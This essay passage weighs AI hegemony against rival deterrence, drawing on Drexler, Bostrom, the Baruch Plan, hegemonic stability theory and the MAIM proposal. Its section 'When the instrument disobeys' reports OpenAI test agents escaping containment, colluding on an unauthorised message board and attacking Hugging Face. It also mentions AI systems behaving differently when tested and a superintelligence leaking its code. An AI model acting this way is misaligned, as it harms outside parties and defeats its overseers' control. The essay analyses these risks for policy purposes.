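The scale matters because interceptors could greatly outnumber missiles. Drexler's earlier essay *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024) calls the usual assumption of roughly equal attack and defence misleading. Suppose an interceptor hits only one missile in twenty. If automated factories built a hundred interceptors for every missile, and each had an independent chance of hitting, fewer than 1% of the missiles would get through. The real figure could be much higher, because a decoy that fooled one interceptor might fool them all. If only one side had the interceptors, it could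 attack without fear of retaliation, so both sides would have to deploy them at about the same pace.

Drexler uses "coercive cooperation" to mean pressuring a rival to accept an arrangement that benefits both sides. He borrows a distinction between threats and warnings from Thomas Schelling, a theorist of nuclear strategy. A threat is a promise to punish the other side in a way that would also harm the side making the threat, such as using nuclear weapons to defend an ally, and the other side may not believe it. A warning describes what would happen anyway. Drexler would mostly rely on the warning that an unrestrained AI race might destroy both countries.

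He thinks a rival that understood mutual security was possible and still refused it would be showing signs of hostile intent, so more military preparation would be a natural response and not a punishment. But a rival that was behind in AI might be unable to check whether the proposed defences were harmless, and might refuse out of fear. It would then see the extra preparation as proof that its fear was justified.

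Drexler gives each side 95 points if both cooperate. If one dominates, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both try to dominate, neither knows which of those two scores it will get. A government would therefore prefer the contest to cooperation only if it had a better than 97.5% chance of winning.

By the same numbers, a country still gains 5 points by secretly seeking domination while its rival cooperates. Inspections and defences have to remove that temptation, and a 3% chance that cheating ends in the cheater's own defeat would be enough. Drexler acknowledges that valuing domination at 100 may understate the joy of crushing an enemy or regaining sacred national soil. If a government valued it at 150, the chance of defeat would have to be above 22% to deter cheating. The proposal therefore depends heavily on whether governments mainly want to be rich and safe.

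Another difficulty is that some attacks may take far fewer resources than any defence against them. A defender has to protect every weak point because an attacker needs only one. Someone who can engineer one virus can probably release two, and a health system that can handle one pandemic may collapse under two at once. Rendall and colleagues say that more research is needed to find out whether and how anyone could tilt the balance towards defenders.

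To prevent engineered pandemics, Drexler suggests that AI could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and step in before anyone made the virus. That might well work, but it is very close to Bostrom's preventive policing, since the peacekeeper would again need to see into every laboratory and be able to stop whoever was working there. Drexler acknowledges that this much power to intervene suggests dystopian prospects.

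Whether enforcement can be separated from attack depends on the threat. A software patch protects the people who install it and threatens nobody, although the AI that found the flaw could have exploited it instead. Missile interceptors are fairly safe when both sides have them. Preventing one person from making a virus, or one secret laboratory from training a superintelligence, seems to require powers that a tyrant would also want.

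Drexler wants governments to prepare plans so that they can switch to defence late in the race, before a crisis. He doesn't expect them to change course now, but he thinks AI might let them make the switch within months. Bostrom is more pessimistic about timing, because international agreements can take decades even when the stakes are clear to everyone. A late switch would also require both governments to rely on AI for designs, factories and much of the inspection.

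### When the instrument disobeys

Any plan to police the world with AI assumes that the AI will do what its owner wants. An enforcer would depend heavily on this assumption, because its AI would need permission to break into other countries' computers and act quickly once inside.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out and attacked Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated the hack over several days on an unauthorised shared message board.

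About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly, not the one or two people had first believed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files while trying to work out how to get past a common hacking evaluation.

The incident was far from an attempt to take over the world, and it is only weak evidence that AI would ever try. It is better evidence about containment, because the agents were pursuing an ordinary goal when they attacked a company unrelated to the task OpenAI had intended. They also cooperated through the message board, which is a reason to doubt that an enforcer could keep its AI in check just by having some copies watch the others.

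An enforcer couldn't keep its AI sealed off once it was at work, because its job would be to operate inside other people's networks. This would be true even if a military laboratory were more careful than a company in a hurry and tested the AI on computers with no outside connection. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that labs can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

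Testing an AI beforehand would give only limited reassurance. Rendall and colleagues note that leading AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour in response. An AI might therefore behave well in every exercise but differently once it had real power over foreign networks. A rival could also try to manipulate it, since there is plenty of evidence that carefully designed inputs can make today's systems ignore their instructions.

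The enforcer's AI might even spread the technology it was supposed to contain. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, who suggested that a superintelligence could send copies of its source code to foreign governments with little to lose, along with engineering instructions and a promise to help them dominate the world.

Rival governments could lose control of advanced AI just as a hegemon could, and several governments racing to build it might make more mistakes than a single government would. A hegemon could work more slowly. But if its AI escaped, the hegemon would already have disarmed the other countries that might have helped to stop it.

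### Comparing the risks

A dominant power might still be the safer choice if rivalry is dangerous enough. The example below uses invented numbers to compare the two.

Suppose rival powers face a 1% chance of catastrophic war every year. Their chance of avoiding one for 50 years is 0.99^50, or about 0.61. Now suppose one power tries to dominate the rest, and the attempt carries a 25% chance of catastrophic war. If it succeeds peacefully, suppose there is a 20% chance of a later disaster, such as losing control of its AI. The chance of avoiding both is 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.60.

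The two paths are about equally safe, but small changes in the assumptions are enough to make one safer than the other. The table shows the effect of halving and doubling each assumption while keeping the others fixed.

| Assumption | Survival if halved | Survival if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon of 50 years | Rivals 0.78, hegemon 0.60 | Rivals 0.37, hegemon 0.60 |
| 1% yearly chance of war between rivals | Rivals 0.78, hegemon 0.60 | Rivals 0.36, hegemon 0.60 |
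| 25% chance of war on the way to dominance | Rivals 0.61, hegemon 0.70 | Rivals 0.61, hegemon 0.40 |
| 20% chance of later disaster under the hegemon | Rivals 0.61, hegemon 0.68 | Rivals 0.61, hegemon 0.45 |

The result depends most on the yearly risk and the time horizon, because the risk between rivals accumulates each year, while the hegemon's risks in this example come only once. Someone who cares mainly about the next 25 years should prefer the rivals. Over 100 years, the rivals would have to reduce their yearly risk to about 0.5% to do as well as the hegemon.

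Historians and political scientists disagree about the yearly risk of nuclear war enough to change whether seeking dominance makes sense. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on near misses, that the superpowers had a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war. Even odds over 45 years would mean a risk of about 1.5% a year. He also cites Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who think the probability has always been very low. At 0.1% a year, the rivals would have a 95% chance of surviving 50 years, and seeking dominance would be reckless.

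The example also assumes a constant yearly risk. If rivals faced 1% a year for ten years and then reduced it to 0.2%, perhaps through better defences or an agreement, their chance of surviving 50 years would be 0.83. An advocate of dominance has to believe that rivalry is very dangerous and will stay that way for a long time.

The example is biased against the hegemon in one respect, because war is the only risk it counts for the rivals. The rivals could also lose control of AI. If that added 0.5 percentage points to their annual risk, their chance of surviving 50 years would fall to 0.47.

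In another respect it is too generous, because it assumes that a bid for dominance either starts a war or succeeds. The bid might also fail without a war, leaving the rivals where they started, or angrier. If half of the bids that avoided war failed, and the original risk of 1% a year then applied for 50 years, the chance of survival after a bid would be about 0.53. The weaker the case that a leader could gain a decisive advantage, the more likely such a failure is.

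## Have dominant powers kept the peace before?

From July 1945 until August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It also had by far the world's largest economy, and the Soviet Union, its main rival, had just lost more than 20 million people in a war. If a big lead in one technology were enough to stop an arms race, it should have done so then. American leaders could have used the monopoly to negotiate international control of the bomb, or to force the Soviet Union to abandon its programme. They failed to negotiate control and never seriously tried force before the monopoly ended.

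### How large the arsenal was

The American arsenal was tiny at first. The table compares figures the Department of Energy released in 1993 with the estimates in *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group.

| End of year | Department of Energy | NRDC |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
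| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The official figures are probably more accurate, because the department had the records, but even they overstate what the Air Force could have dropped at short notice. In April 1947 there were probably enough parts for about seven bombs, and none was fully assembled. By the department's count, the bombs in the 1948 stockpile had a combined yield of 1.25 megatons, less than that of one large hydrogen bomb of the 1950s.

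Hardly anybody knew how many nuclear weapons the United States had. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put them under civilian control, asked in a 1949 speech whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. According to the speech, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew. The secrecy hid America's weakness from Moscow, but it also meant that most American politicians didn't know what their country could threaten to do.

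### The attempt at international control

Some people saw an arms race coming before the atomic bomb existed. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating. That September, the American science officials Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned that other countries could catch up within four years. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how such ideas had become official policy by early 1946.

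The most detailed American plan was the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and other experts wrote for the State Department. They proposed that a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb, because they didn't think inspections would be enough. Countries could still have nuclear power stations, using "denatured" fuel that the experts wrongly believed nobody could turn into a weapon. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages once the agency existed.

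The agency would also spread its plants across several countries. If the arrangement collapsed, each power could seize the plants on its own soil, and none would start the next race far ahead. An enforcer's tools could also serve an aggressor, and the arrangement cleverly addressed this by ensuring that no single country held them. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement would have relied on openness and cooperation more than on immediate punishment.

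Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States in the UN talks, thought this was too soft. On June 14, 1946, he told the delegates that they had to make "a choice between the quick and the dead", in a speech that Williams (2005) quotes. Baruch kept the new agency but changed the terms:

- No country could use its Security Council veto in atomic matters.
- Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which might include atomic attack.
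- The process would start with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything important.
- Private companies, not the agency, would do the mining and refining.

Zaidi and Dafoe describe the survey as a "hidden U.S. veto". America could have used it to learn where the Soviet Union kept its uranium and then withdrawn, losing little and keeping its bombs.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko made the opposite proposal. Every country would ban atomic weapons and destroy any it had within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. America would therefore have disarmed almost at once and relied on Stalin's courts to punish Soviet cheating.

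The Soviet Union had clear reasons to refuse Baruch's terms. It would have had to open its territory to foreign inspectors in return for what *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan* (2026), a post on LessWrong, calls a "pinky promise" that America would eventually disarm. Most UN members were friendlier to Washington than to Moscow, so without a veto the Soviet government would have had little protection against a vote to punish it. It was also well on the way to its own bomb, having sped up its project after Hiroshima. In December 1946, ten countries voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

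Gentler terms might not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe call its failure "overdetermined" because the two governments distrusted each other and had conflicting interests all over the world. They say that by mid-1946 Washington had given up hope and both governments were negotiating for propaganda. People still disagree about how sincere the original offer was. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* introduces it as an early, serious attempt at control, while one historian cited by Zaidi and Dafoe thinks Baruch designed it as a propaganda ploy.

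### Russell, von Neumann and preventive war

Others thought the United States should use its monopoly to force an agreement while it still could. The best known was the philosopher Bertrand Russell, whom many readers considered a pacifist. In October 1945 he proposed that America lead a confederation of countries and press the Soviet Union to join. If Moscow still refused after being given time to consider, he thought war would be justified, and "a *casus belli* would not be difficult to find". Russell had supported appeasing Hitler in the 1930s, regretted it, and didn't want to make the same mistake with Stalin.

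Scholars still argue about whether this amounted to advocating preventive war, a war that a country starts because it expects a worse one later. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, says it did not, because Russell wanted to threaten war in order to prevent it. Perkins (1994) says Russell did advocate preventive war, but only if the Soviets refused, and that he usually expected them to give in. When a BBC interviewer asked Russell in 1959 whether he had advocated such a war, he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it" (The Spectator, 1996). Blitz thinks Russell's later recollections were confused.

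The distinction would have mattered less to an American president than it does to philosophers. If Stalin had refused, the president would have had to start a nuclear war or admit he was bluffing.

Von Neumann, who had helped design the bomb, attached no such condition. According to his obituary in Life magazine, *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957), he wanted America to build more powerful weapons and use them before the Soviets had any. He believed that world government was inevitable but could never come while Soviet communism dominated half the globe. In his most famous remark, he asked why people who wanted to bomb the Russians tomorrow shouldn't do it today, and why they should wait until five o'clock if they could do it at one. Blair dates the remark to 1950, when the American nuclear monopoly had already ended. Blitz traces later versions of the quotation back to Blair's article,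 so the exact words depend on one journalist's account.

Russell and von Neumann both wanted something like Bostrom's singleton and thought America had only a few years to create it. Blitz describes two alternatives from the same period. Albert Einstein also wanted a world government, but proposed to set it up without the Soviet Union if necessary and let it join later. The diplomat George Kennan thought America should patiently contain Soviet expansion. He warned that clumsy threats could make it too hard for the Soviet government to yield, even if yielding was common sense.

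### Why the monopoly brought neither control nor obedience

James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, had taken a hard line towards Moscow, but he came to support international control of nuclear weapons in late 1945, after realising that the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations.

Berlin was a harder test. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked ground traffic to the western half of the city, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany, even though only the United States had atomic bombs. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain. This was the type that had bombed Hiroshima, but these aircraft weren't equipped to carry atomic weapons. The Americans and British supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. Fear of the bomb didn't stop him from starting the crisis, but it may have limited how far he went, since he never ordered his forces to shoot down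 the transport planes.

The shortage of bombs explains much of this. In May 1949 an American military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning Western Europe. Stalin couldn't strike American cities, but he could respond to an attack by invading Western Europe. The United States had cut its own forces from about 12 million people to under two million because voters wanted the soldiers home.

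Poor intelligence made the monopoly even harder to use. American planners had to map Soviet targets partly from captured German photographs. They also overestimated how long the monopoly would last, which gave the president little reason to risk a war early. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets might need 20 years to build a bomb, and in July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most likely date. The first Soviet test, a few weeks later, surprised most American intelligence officials and military planners.

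But a lack of bombs can't be the whole explanation, because the United States didn't attack when it had many more. By the Department of Energy's count it had 299 in 1950 and 841 in 1952, while the Soviets were only starting to build theirs. Time's *Background For War* (1950) set out the argument for striking that year, which was that America's effective superiority would never be greater, and that once the Soviets had a couple of hundred bombs they could destroy America's industrial centres.

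Truman seems to have decided against a strike partly for moral reasons. Gentile writes that preventive war conflicted with a powerful American ideal of never throwing the first blow, so leaders who favoured it tended to be cryptic about it. NSC-68, the secret strategy paper of April 1950, rejected a surprise attack partly because responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". It also argued that many people in Western Europe would doubt that the war was just, and that America would then struggle to build a satisfactory order after winning.

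It is hard to say how much the moral objection alone influenced Truman's decision. A preventive war would have been bloody and might have lost America its European allies, so he never had to refuse an easy and certain victory. A leader with advanced AI might have that option, for instance if a cyberattack could disable a rival's project without killing anyone.

The political scientist Nuno Monteiro, in work discussed below, doesn't count the United States as a dominant power in 1945–49, because the Soviet Union had clear conventional superiority in Europe and Asia. If he is right, the American nuclear monopoly shows that a lead in one weapon isn't enough to dominate a rival, but it is much weaker evidence of what a country could do if it led in everything.

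### Hegemonic stability theory

Some scholars think dominant powers have kept order in the past. The economist Charles Kindleberger gave the idea its modern form in *The World in Depression* (1973). He argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep because nobody stabilised the world economy. Britain could no longer do it, and the United States was able but unwilling to keep its markets open and lend in a crisis.

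A dominant country may be willing to pay for order because it gets so much of the benefit. Suppose clearing the seas of pirates costs 10 and is worth 30 to the world. A country with half of the world's trade gains 15, so it benefits even if it pays the full cost. If ten countries each have a tenth of the trade, each gains only 3, so they all wait for someone else to pay.

Robert Gilpin extended the argument to security in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), but he didn't think the order would last. The dominant state's costs grow, its rivals copy its technology, and eventually one of them is strong enough to demand different rules. Gilpin argued that a great war has usually decided who sets the rules next. In his theory, a hegemon therefore brings a period of peace, but the end of that period is very dangerous.

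In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane objected that cooperation can outlive the dominant power that helped set it up. Countries maintain institutions such as trade agreements because these make cheating easier to spot and give governments a reputation to protect. He pointed out that rich countries still cooperated in the 1970s and early 1980s, after America's economic dominance had faded.

Most of Keohane's evidence came from trade, money and oil, where a country that is cheated can usually recover and retaliate. Being cheated in an arms race can be fatal, so his argument is weaker there. It still counts against the view that peace requires permanent dominance.

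### British naval supremacy

Britain dominated the oceans for about a century after Napoleon's defeat in 1815. Its navy hunted pirates and slave ships and kept trade routes open, much as Kindleberger's theory would predict. Britain also used the navy to attack China in 1839, after Chinese officials tried to stop the opium trade.

British naval supremacy did little to prevent wars on land. Britain's battleships couldn't do much to stop Prussia from defeating Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, and Britain itself fought Russia in the Crimea. Europe was fairly peaceful in those decades by earlier standards, but the balance among the continental armies was probably part of the reason.

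Germany began to build a large battle fleet in 1898. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned it, wanted a fleet strong enough that Britain would suffer badly in defeating it and then be exposed to other rivals, though he didn't expect to match the Royal Navy. Britain responded with HMS *Dreadnought*, launched in 1906, which was faster than any existing battleship and had far more big guns. It also made Britain's own large fleet of older battleships look obsolete, so Germany could start the new contest much less far behind.

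Britain might have lost its lead even if it had held back, since the United States and Japan were already working on similar ships. The leader in any fast-moving technology faces the same dilemma. Its next breakthrough may make its existing advantage worthless, but if it holds back, a rival may make the breakthrough first.

In 1904 Admiral John Fisher, who championed the *Dreadnought*, suggested to King Edward VII that the British navy make a preventive attack on the German fleet in harbour. The navy had attacked Copenhagen in 1807 to seize the Danish fleet in the same way. The king reportedly told him he must be mad.

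Britain chose to outbuild Germany instead. By 1914 it had roughly 50 percent more dreadnoughts than Germany, which had already shifted money to its army. The First World War broke out anyway, over a crisis in the Balkans. Winning the naval race did not keep the peace because Britain was dominant only at sea. The race had also pushed Britain closer to France and Russia, which helped to draw it into the war.

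### American primacy after 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States became a unipole, the only great power in the world. William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that this arrangement was durable and peaceful. He reasoned that no state could hope to win a contest for leadership against the United States, so none would start one. In his view, the United States could also calm disputes among other important states, because there would be little doubt that the side it backed would win.

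Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, agrees that great powers can't fight each other when there is only one. But he thinks dominance draws that power into wars with weaker countries. A government such as Saddam Hussein's in Iraq doesn't know how far the dominant power will go, and has no other great power to protect it. It may build up its weapons in case the dominant power turns on it, or test that power by making a small grab. The dominant power objects, and they end up at war. If the dominant power instead withdraws from world affairs, other states may fight one another.

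By 2011, the United States had fought in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended. Monteiro compares this with earlier periods using "great-power years", counting one year with six great powers as six. The last row below instead divides his count of wars by the number of decades.

| | 1816–1945: several great powers | 1946–1989: two | 1990–2011: one |
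|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years spent at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars per 100 great-power years | 4.2 | 3.4 | 18.2 |
| Wars involving a great power, per decade | 2.5 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

The unipolar period looks by far the worst on Monteiro's own measures, but the number of great powers affects the result. A war involving one of six great powers in 1860 left the other five at peace, and their peaceful years bring the average down. Wars involving a great power were more frequent per decade before 1945 than after 1989. His percentages are a good guide to how often a dominant power will be fighting, but a poor guide to how violent the world will be. The Cold War has the best figures in every row, although they don't reflect how close it came to nuclear war.

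Wohlforth (2012) replied that unipolarity is the most peaceful system ever. He said four measures were at or near their lowest since the modern system of states began: the number of wars, the number of people killed, military spending as a share of the economy, and a person's chance of dying in organised violence. He dismissed Monteiro's measures as "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". He also conceded that his earlier theory was incomplete, because peace among the major powers depends on the unipole choosing to stay involved.

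Wohlforth and Monteiro disagree less than it first appears. Wohlforth is mostly right about the world as a whole up to 2011, though a low death rate during American dominance doesn't prove that the dominance caused it. Monteiro is right that the dominant power itself fought often. Both wrote before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a major war between a nuclear power and a weaker neighbour. Wohlforth had acknowledged that his original theory applied less well to such disputes, and it is also debatable whether the world was still unipolar by then.

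Monteiro's mechanism seems the more important finding for anyone who wants a hegemon to police AI. The hegemon would have to stop weaker states from building advanced AI that they might want for their own protection. The United States already does this with nuclear weapons. In June 2025 it joined Israel in bombing Iranian nuclear sites at Natanz and Fordow, but it hasn't tried anything similar in North Korea, which already has the bomb. Other governments could reasonably conclude that they should build quickly and in secret.

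Monteiro's theory covers only a unipole that can't direct the foreign policy of every other state. He would call a power that could do so a hegemon. Neither America after 1991 nor Britain before 1914 was close to that strong, so there is no modern example of what the boldest advocates of AI dominance have in mind.

### What carries over to AI

Nuclear weapons and AI differ in ways that matter for a would-be hegemon. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, so the Soviet Union didn't have to match the American arsenal to be reasonably safe. AI has no obvious plateau, so a country one step behind might never feel safe, and a leader might keep some advantage long after its rivals had capable systems. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that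 a country either has the bomb or doesn't, and even an old one transforms its position, whereas the value of AI rises continuously.

This also makes AI harder to control by agreement. Oppenheimer's group could draw a line between dangerous and harmless activities, even if they put it in the wrong place, but the same data centre might train a medical model one month and a cyberweapon the next. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, thinks that nuclear-style governance could suit AI that is seriously dangerous, expensive to acquire and dependent on physical assets that somebody can monitor. The largest models currently meet the last two conditions fairly well, but they might not if better algorithms let people build dangerous systems with fewer chips.

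Truman could offer to give up America's bombs because his government owned them. Private companies own the leading AI models and earn money from them in many industries, so a president who wanted to place the models under an international body would have to overcome opposition from those companies as well as from Beijing. In 1946, people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, yet international control failed. It may be harder to achieve for AI, a danger that many politicians still regard as science fiction.

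Other differences make cooperation look easier now. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the governments of the 1940s knew less about each other and had incompatible economic systems, which made their relations more zero-sum than those of today's great powers. They wrote this in 2021, and it looks somewhat optimistic after several years of chip controls. They also warn that the episode is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome. It is therefore safer to draw lessons from how people behaved than from their failure.

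The most useful lesson from the Baruch Plan is probably about the order of concessions. Baruch asked the weaker side to reveal its secrets while the stronger side kept its weapons, and Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China has much the same problem. The plan to spread the agency's plants among several countries was at least meant to give the Soviets some protection if the Americans broke their word.

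History is less clear about whether a leader would use force to stay ahead. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that preventive war over AGI is unlikely, but that a state would be more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly than to prevent a rival's. The United States had a nuclear monopoly in the 1940s and did not go to war to keep it, which fits their low estimate. But it also expected the monopoly to last longer than it did, and it would have had to fight the very large Soviet army.

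America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and Truman's advisers never settled on a plan for using it. Zaidi and Dafoe find that officials in those years mostly pursued short-term aims with poor information. If America's lead in AI is closer to seven months, its government would have about a seventh as long to decide how to use it.

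## Can rivals deter each other instead?

If America were seven months ahead, China would have seven months to decide whether to stop it. In early 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no great power would stand by while a rival became dominant. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect governments to threaten to sabotage any AI project that might let its owner dominate everyone else, and a convincing enough threat would deter anyone from attempting one.

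They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without the other destroying it in return. The idea of bombing data centres is slightly older. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), begins with a 2023 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted an international moratorium whose members would be willing to enforce it by destroying a rogue data centre from the air. MAIM could start without such an agreement, because each great power would be acting for its own safety.

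### How MAIM would work

The argument for deterrence starts with China's reason, as the country that is behind, to stop America from building superintelligence. America could use the AI to dominate China, or lose control of it and endanger everyone, including China. American promises to use it peacefully wouldn't remove China's reason to stop the project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that even America's allies would have reason to worry about America losing control.

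China could start with espionage, then covertly interfere with training, then use cyberattacks to disable data centres, and finally bomb them. Each step would do some damage and signal that a worse one may follow. Delaney extends this sequence to nuclear weapons, but thinks China is much less likely to take the violent steps than the quiet ones.

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes both a prediction and a recommendation. It predicts that states will threaten each other's AI projects whether or not anyone plans it, and it recommends that they make these threats safer and more predictable by taking several measures:

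- Governments would tell each other which AI projects they consider intolerable and how they would respond.
- Companies would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- Nobody would fortify AI projects so heavily that rivals saw it as a drastic escalation.
- Inspectors, helped by AI, would check what the data centres were doing.

Leaving an expensive data centre exposed to attack would resemble what the superpowers did in 1972, when they agreed to limit their missile defences because each felt safer if both stayed vulnerable.

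The paper combines MAIM with two more conventional policies, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and reckless governments, for instance by tracking the chips. Competitiveness includes making more AI chips and drones in America and letting more foreign AI scientists immigrate. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz has few objections to these two policies, and most of his doubts are about MAIM.

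However, nonproliferation and MAIM conflict. A company that could keep out Chinese intelligence would also be hard to sabotage quietly, so Delaney says that people who favour MAIM shouldn't want companies to reach the highest security level. Companies would have to keep out terrorists while remaining vulnerable to Chinese spies. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* suggested that theft could even help, because a stolen model narrows the gap between rivals. But every government that steals a model is another possible source for terrorists.

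### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work and find that MAIM fails or might fail to meet each one. Four questions cover most of their concerns.

| Question | Nuclear attack | Bid for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Can the other side see it? | Yes, within minutes of a missile launch | It can see the data centres, but not what the AI can do |
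| Is there a clear red line? | Yes, launching a weapon | Perhaps full automation of AI research, which may arrive gradually |
| Would the response work? | Almost certainly, because enough warheads would survive | It might delay the project by weeks or by years |
| Would the other side believe the threat? | Usually, after decades of experience | Unclear, because governments have no such experience |

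Hendrycks and Khoja think that critics rely too much on the comparison with MAD. Under MAD, a state threatens to punish an attack after it happens, while under MAIM it would stop a project before it succeeds. A saboteur therefore doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike, and sabotage works whether or not the victim knows who was responsible. This means some of the seven conditions don't apply, but a government would still need to know when to act and have an effective way to do so.

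### Seeing a bid for dominance

The largest data centres are hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja note that these centres contain billions of dollars' worth of hardware and give off so much heat that their owners can't easily put them underground. But a satellite photograph doesn't show whether the owners are using the chips to answer customers' questions or to design the next AI. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers might learn to spread training over many sites.

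Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), all at RAND, pressed this objection soon after the paper appeared. Their *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* warned that both sides would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates their argument and doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

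Even good spies could mislead their government. Suppose there is a 5% chance that America has secretly automated its AI research this year. Chinese intelligence has a 90% chance of noticing if it has, and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm if it hasn't. An alarm would be right only about 32% of the time, because it is so much more likely that America hasn't automated its research. Inspections that cut the false alarm rate to 1% would raise this to about 83%.

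Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM. Governments would still spy on each other and make mistakes, and inspections would at least reduce those mistakes. They are right that MAIM doesn't create the uncertainty. But it could make mistakes more dangerous, because a government that has prepared its armed forces to attack data centres can act on a false alarm much faster than one that hasn't.

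### Drawing the red line

Even a government that could see everything inside its rival's data centres would have to decide what to forbid. Wildeford and Delaney worry about "salami slicing", in which the side that is ahead advances in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja say they have already proposed a red line at "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development. In their view, sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems were designing the next generation without people. Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research in August 2026 under human supervision, which would still be permitted. It is less clear what China should do when the figure reaches 60%, or 95% with a few engineers still approving the results. The company that produces the figure would also have good reason to keep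 it below the line.

David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI essay in a personal capacity, has a different objection. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he thinks a recursion could take only days or weeks, so rivals would notice too late to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier red line if necessary.

Both could be right about different parts of the process. If capability doubled every two weeks and China took eight weeks to detect that an American AI had crossed the line, debate it and act, the AI would by then be 16 times as capable. That might not be enough to defeat China, but it could be enough to protect the project from cyberattacks. MAIM works best when AI progresses at a moderate speed. If progress is too fast, nobody can respond in time, and if it is slow enough, Delaney points out, America may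 never get a decisive advantage and China may have no reason to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, but nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia doesn't know exactly what would get one of its jets shot down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would be shot down whatever they did.

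Vague threats can evidently deter. But when a power grid fails or a jet crosses a border, the defender knows that something has happened. A company that automates a little more of its research every month gives no such signal. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that governments could clarify the line that rivals must not cross by talking continually and, if that failed, by starting with mild sabotage as a warning. Talking is the better way, because a government that first learned of the line from an attack might see the attack as the start of a war.

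### Would sabotage work?

Nuclear retaliation would leave an attacker far worse off than if it had not attacked. Sabotage might only leave a country without superintelligence, as it would be if it had obeyed the threat. Rehman and colleagues, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a country therefore has little to lose by trying to build it.

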